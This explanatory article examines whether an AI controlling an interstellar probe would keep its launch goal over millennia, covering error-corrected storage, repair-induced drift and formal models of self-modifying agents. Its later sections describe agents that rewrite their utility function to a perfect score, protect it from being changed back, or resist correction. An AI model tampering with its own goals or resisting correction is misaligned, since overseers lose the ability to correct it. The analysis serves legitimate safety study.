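# Goal stability in AI probes that act for millennia without oversight

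## What would a probe beyond contact decide for itself, and what is goal drift?

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star. Nobody has yet launched one towards a chosen star, but engineers have published designs since the 1970s, and the idea of putting a machine intelligence on board is older still. A probe near another star is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer, so an AI on board, the *controller*, has to run the craft and make its decisions. Its makers give it a goal before departure, the *launch goal*, and can do very little to check on it afterwards. On the longer missions the controller would have to work for thousands of years, repairing its own hardware and perhaps building other probes. The problem of goal stability is whether the controller would still be pursuing the launch goal by then.

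### How long an answer takes

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in September 1977, has gone further than any other spacecraft. In November 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometres, so a command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply another 24 (Greenwood 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). The craft was faulty at the time. On 14 November the mission team found that it had stopped sending science and engineering data (NASA 2026, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*). "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," said the project manager, Suzanne Dodd (quoted in Foust 2026, *Light-day journey*). A similar fault in November 2023 kept engineers busy until June 2024 (Tangermann 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*).

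The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away, some 1,500 times as far as Voyager 1 is now. A probe there that sent a question home would wait more than eight years for the answer, and a repair that needed ten exchanges would take 84 years. Ronald Bracewell, who in 1960 proposed sending intelligent probes to make contact with other civilisations, suggested that neighbouring technological cultures are 1,000 light-years or more apart. At 1,000 light-years, a probe would wait 2,000 years for one answer.

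The journeys are longer than the delays. At Voyager 1's average pace of 49 years per light-day, a trip to Proxima, the nearest star, would take about 75,000 years. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) reviews studies of galactic exploration, several of which assume a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe would reach Proxima in about 42 years and a star 1,000 light-years away in 10,000 years.

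Hein and Baxter (2018) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that engineers on Earth could still transmit an improved AI to a probe after it arrived, much as they now send new software to spacecraft. But even at the nearest star, the engineers' information about the probe would be at least four years old, and the update would take at least four more to arrive. Such updates might correct a slow mistake at a nearby star, but they would come too late for anything urgent.

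### Stopping and waiting for orders

Present spacecraft mostly deal with surprises by waiting. When BepiColombo, a European and Japanese craft, fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, the burn ended early and the craft put itself into safe mode. A spacecraft in safe mode stops all inessential activity and keeps itself safe, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) definition cited by Tangermann (2026) in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*. People on the ground then traced the problem to a software glitch, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. The Mars rover Perseverance entered safe mode the same month after both of its ultra-high-frequency radios malfunctioned, according to Rabie (2026) in *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*.

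Perseverance carries a program, the On Board Planner, that makes scheduling decisions on the spot (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). It has raised the rover's scientific output by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The planner can rearrange a day's work, but it doesn't decide the purpose of that work, and people on Earth decide how to respond when something truly new happens.

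At another star, going into safe mode and asking for help could lose the mission. BepiColombo reached orbit even though its burn produced only about 77% of the planned change in speed. A probe arriving at a tenth of the speed of light with the same shortfall in its braking would still be moving at about 7,000 kilometres a second, fast enough to cover the distance from the Sun to Neptune in eight days. It would be far past the star while its request for help was still a long way from Earth.

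### Four kinds of probe

How much a controller must decide alone depends on its mission. Andreas Hein, of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, and the novelist Stephen Baxter sort AI probes into four types.

An Explorer carries out a science mission that people planned in advance, in a system that astronomers have already studied from afar. It can make spare parts, but only from designs it brought along. Even this modest craft has to correct its course and handle faults throughout the flight. On arrival at Alpha Centauri, the system that includes Proxima, it would have to follow a complicated path into orbit around a double star, release smaller probes and decide which of them got priority for resources such as the link to Earth.

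A Philosopher also sets its own research programme, forming hypotheses about what it finds and testing them. Hein and Baxter give the example of AXIS, a probe in Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels*, which sees circular structures on a planet, supposes that aliens built them, and later disproves this. A Philosopher may also use local material to build smaller probes, or replicas of itself to send to other stars. Its makers set limits on all this in advance, such as planetary protection, the practice of not contaminating other worlds. One candidate Hein and Baxter name for controlling such a probe is a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

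A Founder prepares a place for people to live. Its controller might decide to build colonies in space or on a planet's surface, and might also decide to alter a whole planet's climate. In the most demanding version, the probe carries frozen embryos, or only genetic data, and raises the first generation of colonists with no human adult present. It must then decide what to teach them, and Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint children with a particular set of religious or political values.

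The Ambassador handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence. It must not harm the other culture or put humanity at risk, for instance by revealing Earth's location to someone hostile. It might hide the direction it came from. If the meeting went badly, it might withdraw or destroy itself. Hein and Baxter want a publicly debated protocol, agreed before launch, to guide such choices, but the controller would have to apply it to beings nobody had met when it was written.

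They think most of these tasks do not require an AI with general human abilities, though the Founder's may. The design they sketch switches the main AI off between the stars, where there is no sunlight to power it, but the ship still needs maintenance during the cruise, presumably from a simpler system. If so, the main AI would restart at the destination after spending most of the voyage unable to detect changes to its own memory.

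### A survey probe

Nicholson and Forgan simulated a fleet of probes that follow a simple routine. Each probe reaches a star, scans for signs of life and copies itself, and then parent and copy leave for different stars. Suppose the launch goal of such a probe is to study the star's planets without harming any life there, and to build more probes that do the same. In Hein and Baxter's scheme this survey probe is a Philosopher, with planetary protection written into its instructions.

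In the simulation, a fleet of probes travelling at roughly the speed of present spacecraft took between one and ten million years to explore a box of 200,000 stars. The fleet can double at every stop, so eighteen stops are enough in principle to produce more probes than there are stars in the box. The launch goal would have to last through only a modest number of copyings from parent to new probe, but these would be about a hundred thousand years apart.

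The controller's *world model* is its internal account of what exists and how those things behave, which it uses to predict results. The survey probe's world model covers the orbits of the planets, the state of its fuel tanks, and which traces in an atmosphere point to life. Hein and Baxter compare a world model to the mental model that lets a person think an action through without taking it.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how good it is by the agent's goal. A thorough survey that leaves a living ocean alone would get a high number, and an equally thorough survey that contaminates the ocean would get a low one. (Hein and Baxter use the same term for a different quantity, the total reward that an agent can expect to collect over its lifetime in a given environment, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T), where each r is the reward at one step. That number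 rates the agent's performance. The utility function in the ordinary sense rates outcomes.)

A *policy* is a rule, formally a function, that determines an agent's next action from its past actions and observations. The survey probe's policy might be to orbit first, sample the upper atmosphere, and land only if the samples look sterile. A *successor* is a later version of the controller, or a new controller that it builds.

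### Telling drift from other failures

*Goal drift* is a change over time in what the controller, or a successor, works towards, measured against the launch goal. A controller is faithful if it keeps pursuing the launch goal, even if much else about the probe changes. If the survey probe's cameras fail and it maps a planet by radar instead, it has changed its policy but not its goal. A Philosopher also stays faithful when it drops one research question for a better one, as long as the new question still serves its original mission. To last long, a probe needs *adaptability*, which is the capacity to change its behaviour, beliefs or design to meet unforeseen conditions.

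Failures are harder to classify because different kinds look the same from Earth. If Earth learned that the survey probe had landed on a world with microbes and contaminated it, there could be several explanations. The probe's life detector may have worn out, making the planet look sterile. In that case the probe has lost an ability, but its goal has not changed. Or the makers may have defined life too narrowly, based on the chemistry they knew, and the controller followed their definition exactly. Then the goal was wrong at launch. In goal drift, the controller recognised the microbes by the same standard it would have used at launch, but landed anyway because it no longer gave much weight to avoiding harm. These failures need different remedies, since a new detector would prevent the next accident if the old one was at fault but would do nothing about drift.

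Two fictional machines that Hein and Baxter discuss fall on different sides of these distinctions. HAL 9000, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, breaks down because it has orders to keep the true purpose of the voyage from the crew, so the fault is in its instructions from the start. Ilse, the AI in Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", is a mixed case. It spends 10,000 years taking human embryos to Alpha Centauri, and its failing components cause it to lose first its competence and then its memory of the mission. A last-resort backup restores that memory, but only because enough of Ilse still works to use it.

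In some cases, there may be no fact about whether a controller has drifted or merely filled a gap in its makers' instructions. For example, the makers' words might not settle whether a self-copying crystal counts as life, and the controller might later decide that it doesn't.

### Four routes to a different goal

The most straightforward cause of goal drift is damage. The launch goal has to be stored in physical memory, and Hein and Baxter warn that cosmic rays could destroy circuits even in a computer that is switched off. If the survey probe lost only the words about harming life, that would be worse than losing the whole goal, because the remaining text would still read as a complete and sensible order and the loss would be harder to notice.

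The controller can also come to interpret the record differently even if every stored bit survives. After thousands of years of research, its world model may divide nature into categories that no biologist had thought of at launch, none of which matches the old word "life". The controller must then work out what the word covers, and it may settle on a meaning that excludes creatures its makers would have wanted to protect.

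A third possibility is that the controller alters itself. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own code, memory, hardware or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). Hein and Baxter list as an open problem how to ensure that an AI does no harm if it can modify its own utility function. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an essay on their work, asks whether a self-improving probe might change enough to endanger its mission or the people who built it. A repair meant only to speed up planning could unintentionally change what the controller favours.

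Finally, the controller may build a successor that has a different goal. Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a similar worry in 1983, arguing that a copying error could produce a probe without the goals of a healthy one, which would then multiply like a cancer and perhaps destroy what its makers had sent it to find. Frank Tipler had already given the standard reply in 1980, which is that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in safeguards against corrupted copies, as they already do in electronics. Nicholson and Forgan partly agree with Tipler, concluding that the danger would not stop *every* civilisation from building such machines. That is enough to support their argument that such probes could explore the Galaxy quickly enough to make the absence of any sign of aliens a real puzzle, but it offers little reassurance to anyone about to launch one. Their simulation assumes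 that no probe ever makes a mistake in building or programming a copy, so it cannot show how often safeguards would fail. Tipler's reply also addresses accidents, and does not cover a controller that deliberately redesigns its successor, copies the new design perfectly, and gets the goal wrong.

The routes can combine, as when a damaged goal passes unchanged to every later copy. Natural selection among copies is a separate process. The probes that reproduce fastest come to outnumber the rest, so the goals that are common in a fleet can change even if no single controller's goal does.

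## Can a stored goal survive thousands of years of damage and repair?

Small risks add up over a long voyage. Suppose the record of a probe's launch goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving any one year. Its chance of lasting a century is about 90%, and a thousand years about 37%. Over 10,000 years, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of keeping the record that long, the makers would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in a million.

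Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks how anything, whether a computer file or a species, could have some chance of lasting for ever. If p₁ is the chance of surviving the first year, p₂ is the chance of surviving the second year after surviving the first, and so on, then the chance of surviving n years is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If every p is the same number below 1, this product shrinks towards zero. It can stay above zero for ever only if the yearly odds keep improving fast enough. If each year's risk is roughly 60% of the previous year's, for example, the whole infinite future is only as dangerous as 2.5 years at the first year's odds. A risk proportional to 1/n in the nth year falls too slowly, because the yearly risks add up in proportion to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit.

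A probe does not need to last forever, though. If the record's yearly risk of loss started at 0.1% and fell that slowly, it would still have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Making copies is one way to improve the odds. In Eubanks's example, someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of surviving a year. The owner adds another drive of the same quality every year and rebuilds any that fail, so the data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The chance of that is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The chance of never losing the data is therefore ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, which approaches about 29%. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few years, so starting with ten drives instead of one raises the chance to 99.8%. On a voyage of fixed length, the number of drives doesn't need to grow. Twenty of these drives, rebuilt yearly, would have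 about a 99% chance of keeping the data for 10,000 years.

These figures depend on conditions that a probe may not meet. Something has to supply the new drives. The owner must be able to tell a dead drive from a good one, since a single survivor is enough only if the owner knows which one it is. The drives also have to fail independently. Eubanks shows that any constant yearly chance of an accident that destroys all the drives at once, however small, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero.

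### Comparing copies

Memory often fails one bit at a time, with no obvious sign of error. If each bit in a billion-bit record (125 megabytes, enough for a very long document) has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any given day, one bit flips per day on average. After 10,000 years, or 3.65 million days, about 3.65 million bits are wrong.

With three copies, a program can take the majority value for each bit and rewrite any copy that differs. Two copies would show where they disagree, but not which is right. The three-copy method fails only if two copies of the same bit flip between comparisons. If the program compares them daily, the chance of that is 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, per bit per day. Over a billion bits and 3.65 million days, the expected loss is about 0.01 bits, or roughly a one in a hundred chance of losing any bit on the whole voyage.

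The result depends heavily on how often the program does its work:

| Arrangement | Expected number of wrong bits after 10,000 years |
| --- | --- |
| One copy | 3.65 million |
| Three copies, first compared on arrival | about 40,000 |
| Three copies, compared once a year | about 4 |
| Three copies, compared every day | about 0.01 |

If the main AI is off during the cruise, as Hein and Baxter propose, a smaller system would have to compare the copies. The flip rate in this example is an assumption, because nobody has a good figure for a computer in interstellar space. Hein and Baxter list protecting an AI from interstellar radiation among the neglected subjects in their field. But extra copies can make up for a much higher rate. If bits flipped a thousand times as often, five copies compared daily would still keep the expected loss to about 0.04 bits.

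In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use this kind of arithmetic to argue that AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, without losing information, for millions of years or more. Error-correcting codes can do this with less storage than plain repetition. The noisy channel theorem implies that, for long enough messages, a good code can make the chance of error as small as its designers like while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. Redundancy can also protect calculation if the machine does each step several times on separate hardware and passes on the most common answer. The extra hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

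An error-correcting code can't protect a computer from a meteor strike. To guard against accidents on that scale, the three authors would store copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and replace each one that was lost. Only a catastrophe that struck every location at once, or a deliberate act, could then destroy the record. They are confident in this part of their argument, but somewhat less certain that an AI's motives would stay fixed.

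Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, is just as confident about probes that copy themselves. Ordinary computer memory leaks charge, so the computer has to refresh every bit thousands of times a second, yet very few errors escape correction. Tipler argued for built-in safeguards in 1980, and Wiley suggests adding a checksum, a short number calculated from a file that almost always changes if the file does. A new probe whose instructions failed this test would never start up. Wiley also points out that exploring the Galaxy would take around 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer.

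That comparison counts copyings but leaves out the time between them. A body has to keep its instructions intact for decades, whereas Nicholson and Forgan's slower probes would wait about a hundred thousand years between copyings, so most of the damage would probably happen during that time.

### Faults that reach every copy

The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that copies fail independently. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) describes how often this is false on Earth. At the University of California, Berkeley, a researcher logged every fault in a group of 368 disk drives for six months and found that one power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York. Its work passed correctly to a replica across a river, but both sites relied on the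 same staff, who could not reach the replica through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. The paper concludes that adding copies without making them more independent helps little.

Copies of the record are especially hard to keep independent on a single spacecraft. They are a few metres apart, draw on the same power supply and pass through the same bursts of radiation. Their chips may come from one batch and wear out at the same age. If the yearly chance of an event that ruins every copy is one in 10,000, the record has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, however many copies there are. A 99% chance again requires a yearly risk of about one in a million, and nobody has run a computer for long enough to know whether it meets that standard. Baker and colleagues put the typical life of computing hardware at five years, though Voyager 1, an extreme case,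 has been flying for 49.

Forethought's remedy is to scatter the copies, which requires a planet or a fleet. Probes at different stars could keep spare copies for one another, but a message between them would take years. Each probe would still need local copies to correct routine bit flips, and would use the distant ones after a local disaster.

All three copies also share the comparing program, and a bug in it could write the same wrong value into each of them. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about system administrators, who can usually alter anything, so one person's mistake can ruin every copy they control. On a probe, the controller has this power. If it changes the goal file, by accident or on purpose, error correction will preserve the new text as well as it did the old. Eubanks argues that no general method can predict whether a self-modifying system will one day drop one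 of its own rules. The makers could put the file in memory that the controller cannot rewrite, but then the controller could not refresh it as the material aged.

Forethought expects that an accident big enough to defeat the codes will usually be noticeable, because it will cause visible damage or an immediate malfunction. But for archives, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that silent faults in blocks of data are five times as common as whole-disk failures, and many of these faults come to light only when somebody asks for the data. The survey probe might not need its rule about living worlds until it arrived, after thousands of years in empty space. Regularly comparing the copies would find flipped bits long before then, but it would not test whether the rest of the controller could still use the rule.

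### Repairs that change the reader

A repair often leaves a machine different from how it was before the damage. Voyager 1 is a well-documented example. In November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, although it could still receive commands. Engineers retrieved a readout of the memory in one of its three computers, the one that packages data for transmission, and found that about 3% was corrupt. According to NASA (2024), they traced the loss to a single chip, which may have been hit by a particle from space or may have worn out after 46 years.

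The engineers could not replace Voyager 1's failed memory chip, so they moved the lost code to another part of the memory. No free space was big enough to hold all of it, so they divided the code into sections, stored these in different places, adjusted them to still work together, and updated every reference elsewhere in the memory to the code's old location. On 18 April 2024 they sent the first part, which handles engineering data. A signal took 22½ hours each way, and on 20 April they saw that the change had worked. SpaceNews reported in June that two of the four science instruments had started up immediately after commands sent on 19 May, while the other two needed more work.

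The engineers had major advantages that a distant probe would lack. Their own computers were sound, so the fault could not affect their reasoning about how to fix it. They also had an obvious test of whether a fix had worked, because readable data would come back. Even so, NASA was still trying to diagnose that month's fault on 27 November 2026, according to Tangermann.

Suppose the survey probe, years from any help, develops the same kind of fault in the chip that holds the routine for looking up its prohibitions before a landing. The controller divides the routine, moves the pieces and updates the references, but it misses one in a part of its planning software that has not run since launch. When the probe reaches a planet with microbes, the planning software reads an empty stretch of memory instead of the rule about living worlds, and treats the landing as allowed. The controller has drifted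 from its launch goal even though all three copies of the goal file are intact and the checksum is correct.

There would be many chances for such a mistake. Even if the probe's hardware lasted 50 years, about as long as Voyager 1 has, the controller would have to replace it some 200 times in 10,000 years. Each new generation would have to read the old file the same way. Archivists on Earth often fail at this over much shorter periods. Baker and colleagues describe photographs that become unreadable, with every bit intact, because the camera maker used a proprietary file format and then went out of business. They also describe a firm that closed a laboratory and saved its research on tape, but when someone later wanted the research, nobody knew which tape held what.

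A record can also remain readable but be used for an entirely different purpose, because preserving information does not make later readers share the aims of the people who recorded it. Chinese astronomers of the Shang dynasty carved observations of eclipses on animal bones and tortoise shells in the 12th century BC. About 3,200 years later, as Baker and colleagues relate, researchers used the carvings to work out how much the Earth's rotation had slowed, and from that the viscosity of the mantle.

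### The purpose that Ilse could not test

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist, worked out in some detail how an AI could lose its stored goal in his short story "Long Shot" (1972), though fiction cannot show how real memory would age. Chapter 3 of *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2019) reprints the story with a commentary. The designers of Ilse, the AI in the story, wrongly decide that regular checks of its library of programs would do more harm than leaving the library alone. The magnetic patterns fade over the centuries, and the least used programs go first. By the time Ilse looks for the purpose of the voyage, which it will need only after landing, the record is gone.

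Ilse preserves what is left of its programs by copying each one out and back every seventy years. This stops the fading, but each copying may add errors, and Ilse cannot count them. So its three separate minds each do the copying, and it tests the navigation programs on problems in ballistics and astronomy. Ilse can use a telescope to find out if a program for predicting orbits has gone wrong. A mission's purpose is harder to check, because nothing Ilse could see in the sky would contradict a false one.

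A real controller would have the same difficulty. It could test its knowledge of navigation, chemistry and engineering against the world every day, and correct that knowledge when it failed. Its goal makes no predictions to test, so the controller could only check it against another record of the goal, or against a reader it has reason to trust.

The backup that rescues Ilse's mission is a second memory next to the reactor, beneath the ice in the hull, cold and switched off until the end of the voyage. It is optical, so whatever made the magnetic memory fade need not affect it. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of hardware variety for archives. But Ilse never checks the backup in 10,000 years, which breaks their rule that hidden faults need quick detection, and the backup survives because Vinge wrote the story that way. The commentary gives the story an A+ for realism, mostly for how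 Ilse plans and handles breakdowns, and does not examine how long such a memory would last.

### A goal in a file and a goal in the weights

All these methods store the goal as a document, but a controller's goal might not exist in that form. Forethought contrasts two ways of building an AI. In one, the goal is separate from everything else the AI knows, perhaps as an explicit utility function in its own file, so the AI can learn new facts and methods without changing the goal. Humans seem to work differently. Their values appear to be spread across many habits of thought, intuitions and rules of thumb, which they also use to understand the world.

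A controller made from a neural network might resemble a person in having no written rule against harming life. Its reluctance to land on a living world would come from the combined effect of many weights, some of which might also help it recognise oceans or plan an orbit. Damage would then be harder to interpret than in a goal file, where a wrong bit is in a particular word, because a wrong weight might slightly affect many decisions at once. Formation Research, which agrees with Forethought about the power of error correction, proposes to exploit this weakness against an AI that has fixed a bad goal in place, by adding random noise to the network's weights as it runs. It expects the noise to change what the AI does and make it less competent. The proposal includes no experiment and gives no reason to think that a damaged controller would lose its skills before its goal. Losing its skills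 first would at least make the damage easier to notice.

Weights are numbers, so a probe could keep three copies and compare them daily. If the controller never learned anything, this would protect its goal at least as well as a separate file would, because the weights include whatever interprets the goal. But a controller that meets unforeseen conditions has to learn, and if it learns by adjusting its weights, a lesson about the chemistry of ice might also weaken its concern for living things. Error correction could not catch this, since every step of the calculation would be correct. A checksum would either reject every lesson as damage or, if the controller recalculated it after each lesson, accept them all. Forethought makes the general point that error correction guarantees that data is stored and processed accurately, but does not prevent unwanted changes that come from processing data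 correctly.

The makers could send an untouched copy of the original network with the probe and restore it from time to time. Each restoration would erase whatever the controller had learned since the last one. After 5,000 years, that would include how its own rebuilt hardware worked. The controller could leave notes for the restored copy, but the copy would learn from them, and different notes might lead it to different decisions. Forethought suggests starting several fresh copies for important decisions and informing each in a different way, but accepts that the information a copy needs to judge a case might change its values.

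Storage can protect a goal much better if the goal is kept in a separate file. Good error-correcting codes and frequent comparison of independent copies could plausibly preserve every bit of it for 10,000 years, using very little memory. The controller could also keep learning about everything else. But some component has to turn the file's words into decisions, and in a capable controller that component may itself be a neural network that keeps learning. A change in its weights could then alter how the controller acts on the word "harm", even though the word in the file is unchanged.

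## Would a rational controller choose to keep its launch goal?

Error correction does not help if the controller itself decides to change its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions without anyone telling them to.

Omohundro's argument starts from how an agent makes any choice. The agent predicts what each possible action would lead to and rates those results by its current utility function. Rewriting that function is one possible action, and its effects last for the rest of the agent's existence. Afterwards the agent would work towards something else, so the future would usually go badly by its present standard. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. An agent that can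 foresee such a change has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose the survey probe has spent 3,000 years among lifeless planets, and its controller considers deleting the rule against harming life so that it can plan faster. The controller predicts that a later version without the rule might contaminate a living ocean. The controller's present utility function assigns that outcome a very low value, and the small saving in planning time doesn't make up for it, so the controller keeps the rule.

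The same reasoning gives the controller a motive to protect its memory. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) says that a rational system will store its data redundantly, check it for errors and spread it over several places.

Omohundro calls goal protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it, and he lists three exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage if it expected never to need that part. He thinks this unlikely, though a probe that had found a thousand dead worlds might consider deleting a rule about living ones. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goal, and reveal it, to deter attackers. An agent facing destruction might accept a changed goal that kept some of the original. An Ambassador that met a stronger, hostile civilisation could face either of the last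 two situations.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they argue that an agent that drops a goal never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue a goal she has.

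A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly skips a step needed to get one. Southan answers that a goal's failure is irrelevant in a future where the agent no longer has that goal.

The critic seems right about any agent that cares how the world turns out, because the colour of the wall doesn't depend on who still wants it blue. The survey probe's utility function gives a contaminated ocean a low number whatever the controller wants by then. But a controller could evaluate the future differently, and one that reasoned as Southan describes would have no particular reason to guard its goal. Another participant in the discussion compares two sums an agent might try to maximise. In one, the agent rates every future state by its current values. In the other,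 it rates each state by the values it will have at the time, so it would want to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to reach a weaker version of Omohundro's conclusion. Even if an agent's desires are picked at random, rationality biases the agent towards keeping them, but does not guarantee that it will. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) interprets the recent philosophical criticism as leaving the safety concern in place but calling for more evidence from real systems, such as language models.

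### A model of an agent that can rewrite itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step t the agent acts and then receives an observation, and the record of everything so far is its history, h. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over the whole future, but gives less weight to later ones:

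total = u(step 1) + γ·u(step 2) + γ²·u(step 3) + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent. The total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

Each action in the model has two parts, aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁). The first, wₜ, is what the agent does in the world, such as firing a thruster, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will follow at the next step. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and then follows whatever policy suits that function. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses the same policy or utility function again. The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any step, which overstates what a real machine could do. If an agent with this much freedom leaves its goal alone, one with less freedom should too.

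Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. Because a policy depends on the whole history, a single fixed policy can include learning from experience. The survey probe could revise its theories of chemistry for ten thousand years without choosing a new policy π.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification itself. Makers could add a penalty, but it would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code that makes the same decisions, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

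The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they calculate the value of an action:

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | Seeks it | Cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γV(π)] | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

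E is the average over the observations the agent thinks possible, and V(π) is the value of everything from the next step onwards if policy π makes the choices. A hedonistic agent scores a result with the utility function it will have after the action. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep making the choices, even if the agent modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will make the later choices.

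### The hedonistic controller

Theorem 14 of the paper is about hedonistic agents. Let u′ be a utility function that gives every history the number 1, and let π′ be the policy of switching to u′ at every step. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V(π, h) ≤ V(π′, h).

The reason is simple. No step can score more than 1, and π′ scores 1 every time, so it reaches the maximum of 1/(1−γ).

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that plays by typing its moves into a text interface. The program finds a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function to 1. After that it has no reason to play well, and only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back.

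As soon as it found a way, perhaps during routine maintenance long before it reached a star, a hedonistic survey probe would rewrite its goal so that every outcome earned a perfect score, whether it surveyed an ocean carefully or contaminated it. Everitt and colleagues say that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether it survived, and their paper leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome. Many AI systems learn by maximising rewards, and Everitt and colleagues urge the designers of such systems to take extra care not to build hedonistic agents.

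### The ignorant controller

Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents. Take two policies, π and π̃, that are identical except that at one moment they choose different policies for the next step. Then

V(π̃, h) = V(π, h).

An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its present policy will make all later choices, even if it replaces that policy. It therefore predicts the same future under a good successor policy as under a terrible one, so it has no reason to prefer the good one and might adopt either.

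Physical damage is also a form of self-modification. One of the paper's examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose an ignorant survey controller is short of parts for a new probe. It could take chips from its own planning computer and expect to plan as well as before. The theorem covers only changes that have no other effect on the world, and the agent is indifferent to those. Here the new probe needs the chips, so the controller would prefer to dismantle itself.

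A designer could accidentally build an ignorant controller by giving it a world model in which its actions affect planets and fuel tanks but never the computer it runs on. Such a controller might do well in every test in which it could not alter itself.

### The realistic controller

Theorem 16 is the encouraging result. Suppose a realistic agent's first policy, π₁, is the best possible one by its first utility function, u₁. Let Q₁(h, a) be the value that u₁ gives to taking action a after history h. Then at every later step t,

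Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

However often the agent has rewritten itself by then, it still acts as well by its original goal as its original policy would have.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent is still choosing optimally at step t and considers a next policy that would act worse than π₁ after some possible observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy is worse than π₁ on average. Adopting it would not be optimal, contradicting the assumption. The agent therefore picks a next policy that is also optimal, and the same argument applies at step t+1.

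Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, because these agents maximise exactly what the paper uses to measure performance. The analysis is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument requires an agent to foresee the results of changing itself and to judge them by its present goal. A survey controller that met both conditions could replace slow planning code with faster code that made the same choices, but it would not delete the rule about living worlds.

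Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result, Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. After every history h, the best policy π* chooses some action a and keeps itself as its next policy, so π*(h) = ⟨a, π*⟩. If it ever switched to a strictly better policy, it would not have been the best one. Hibbard stipulates that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, follows the same rule.

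That rule matters when two policies tie, which would happen often to a controller making decisions for thousands of years. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, and still prove that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of an ignorant agent, whose many optimal policies include both harmless and disastrous ones.

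### Where the guarantee stops

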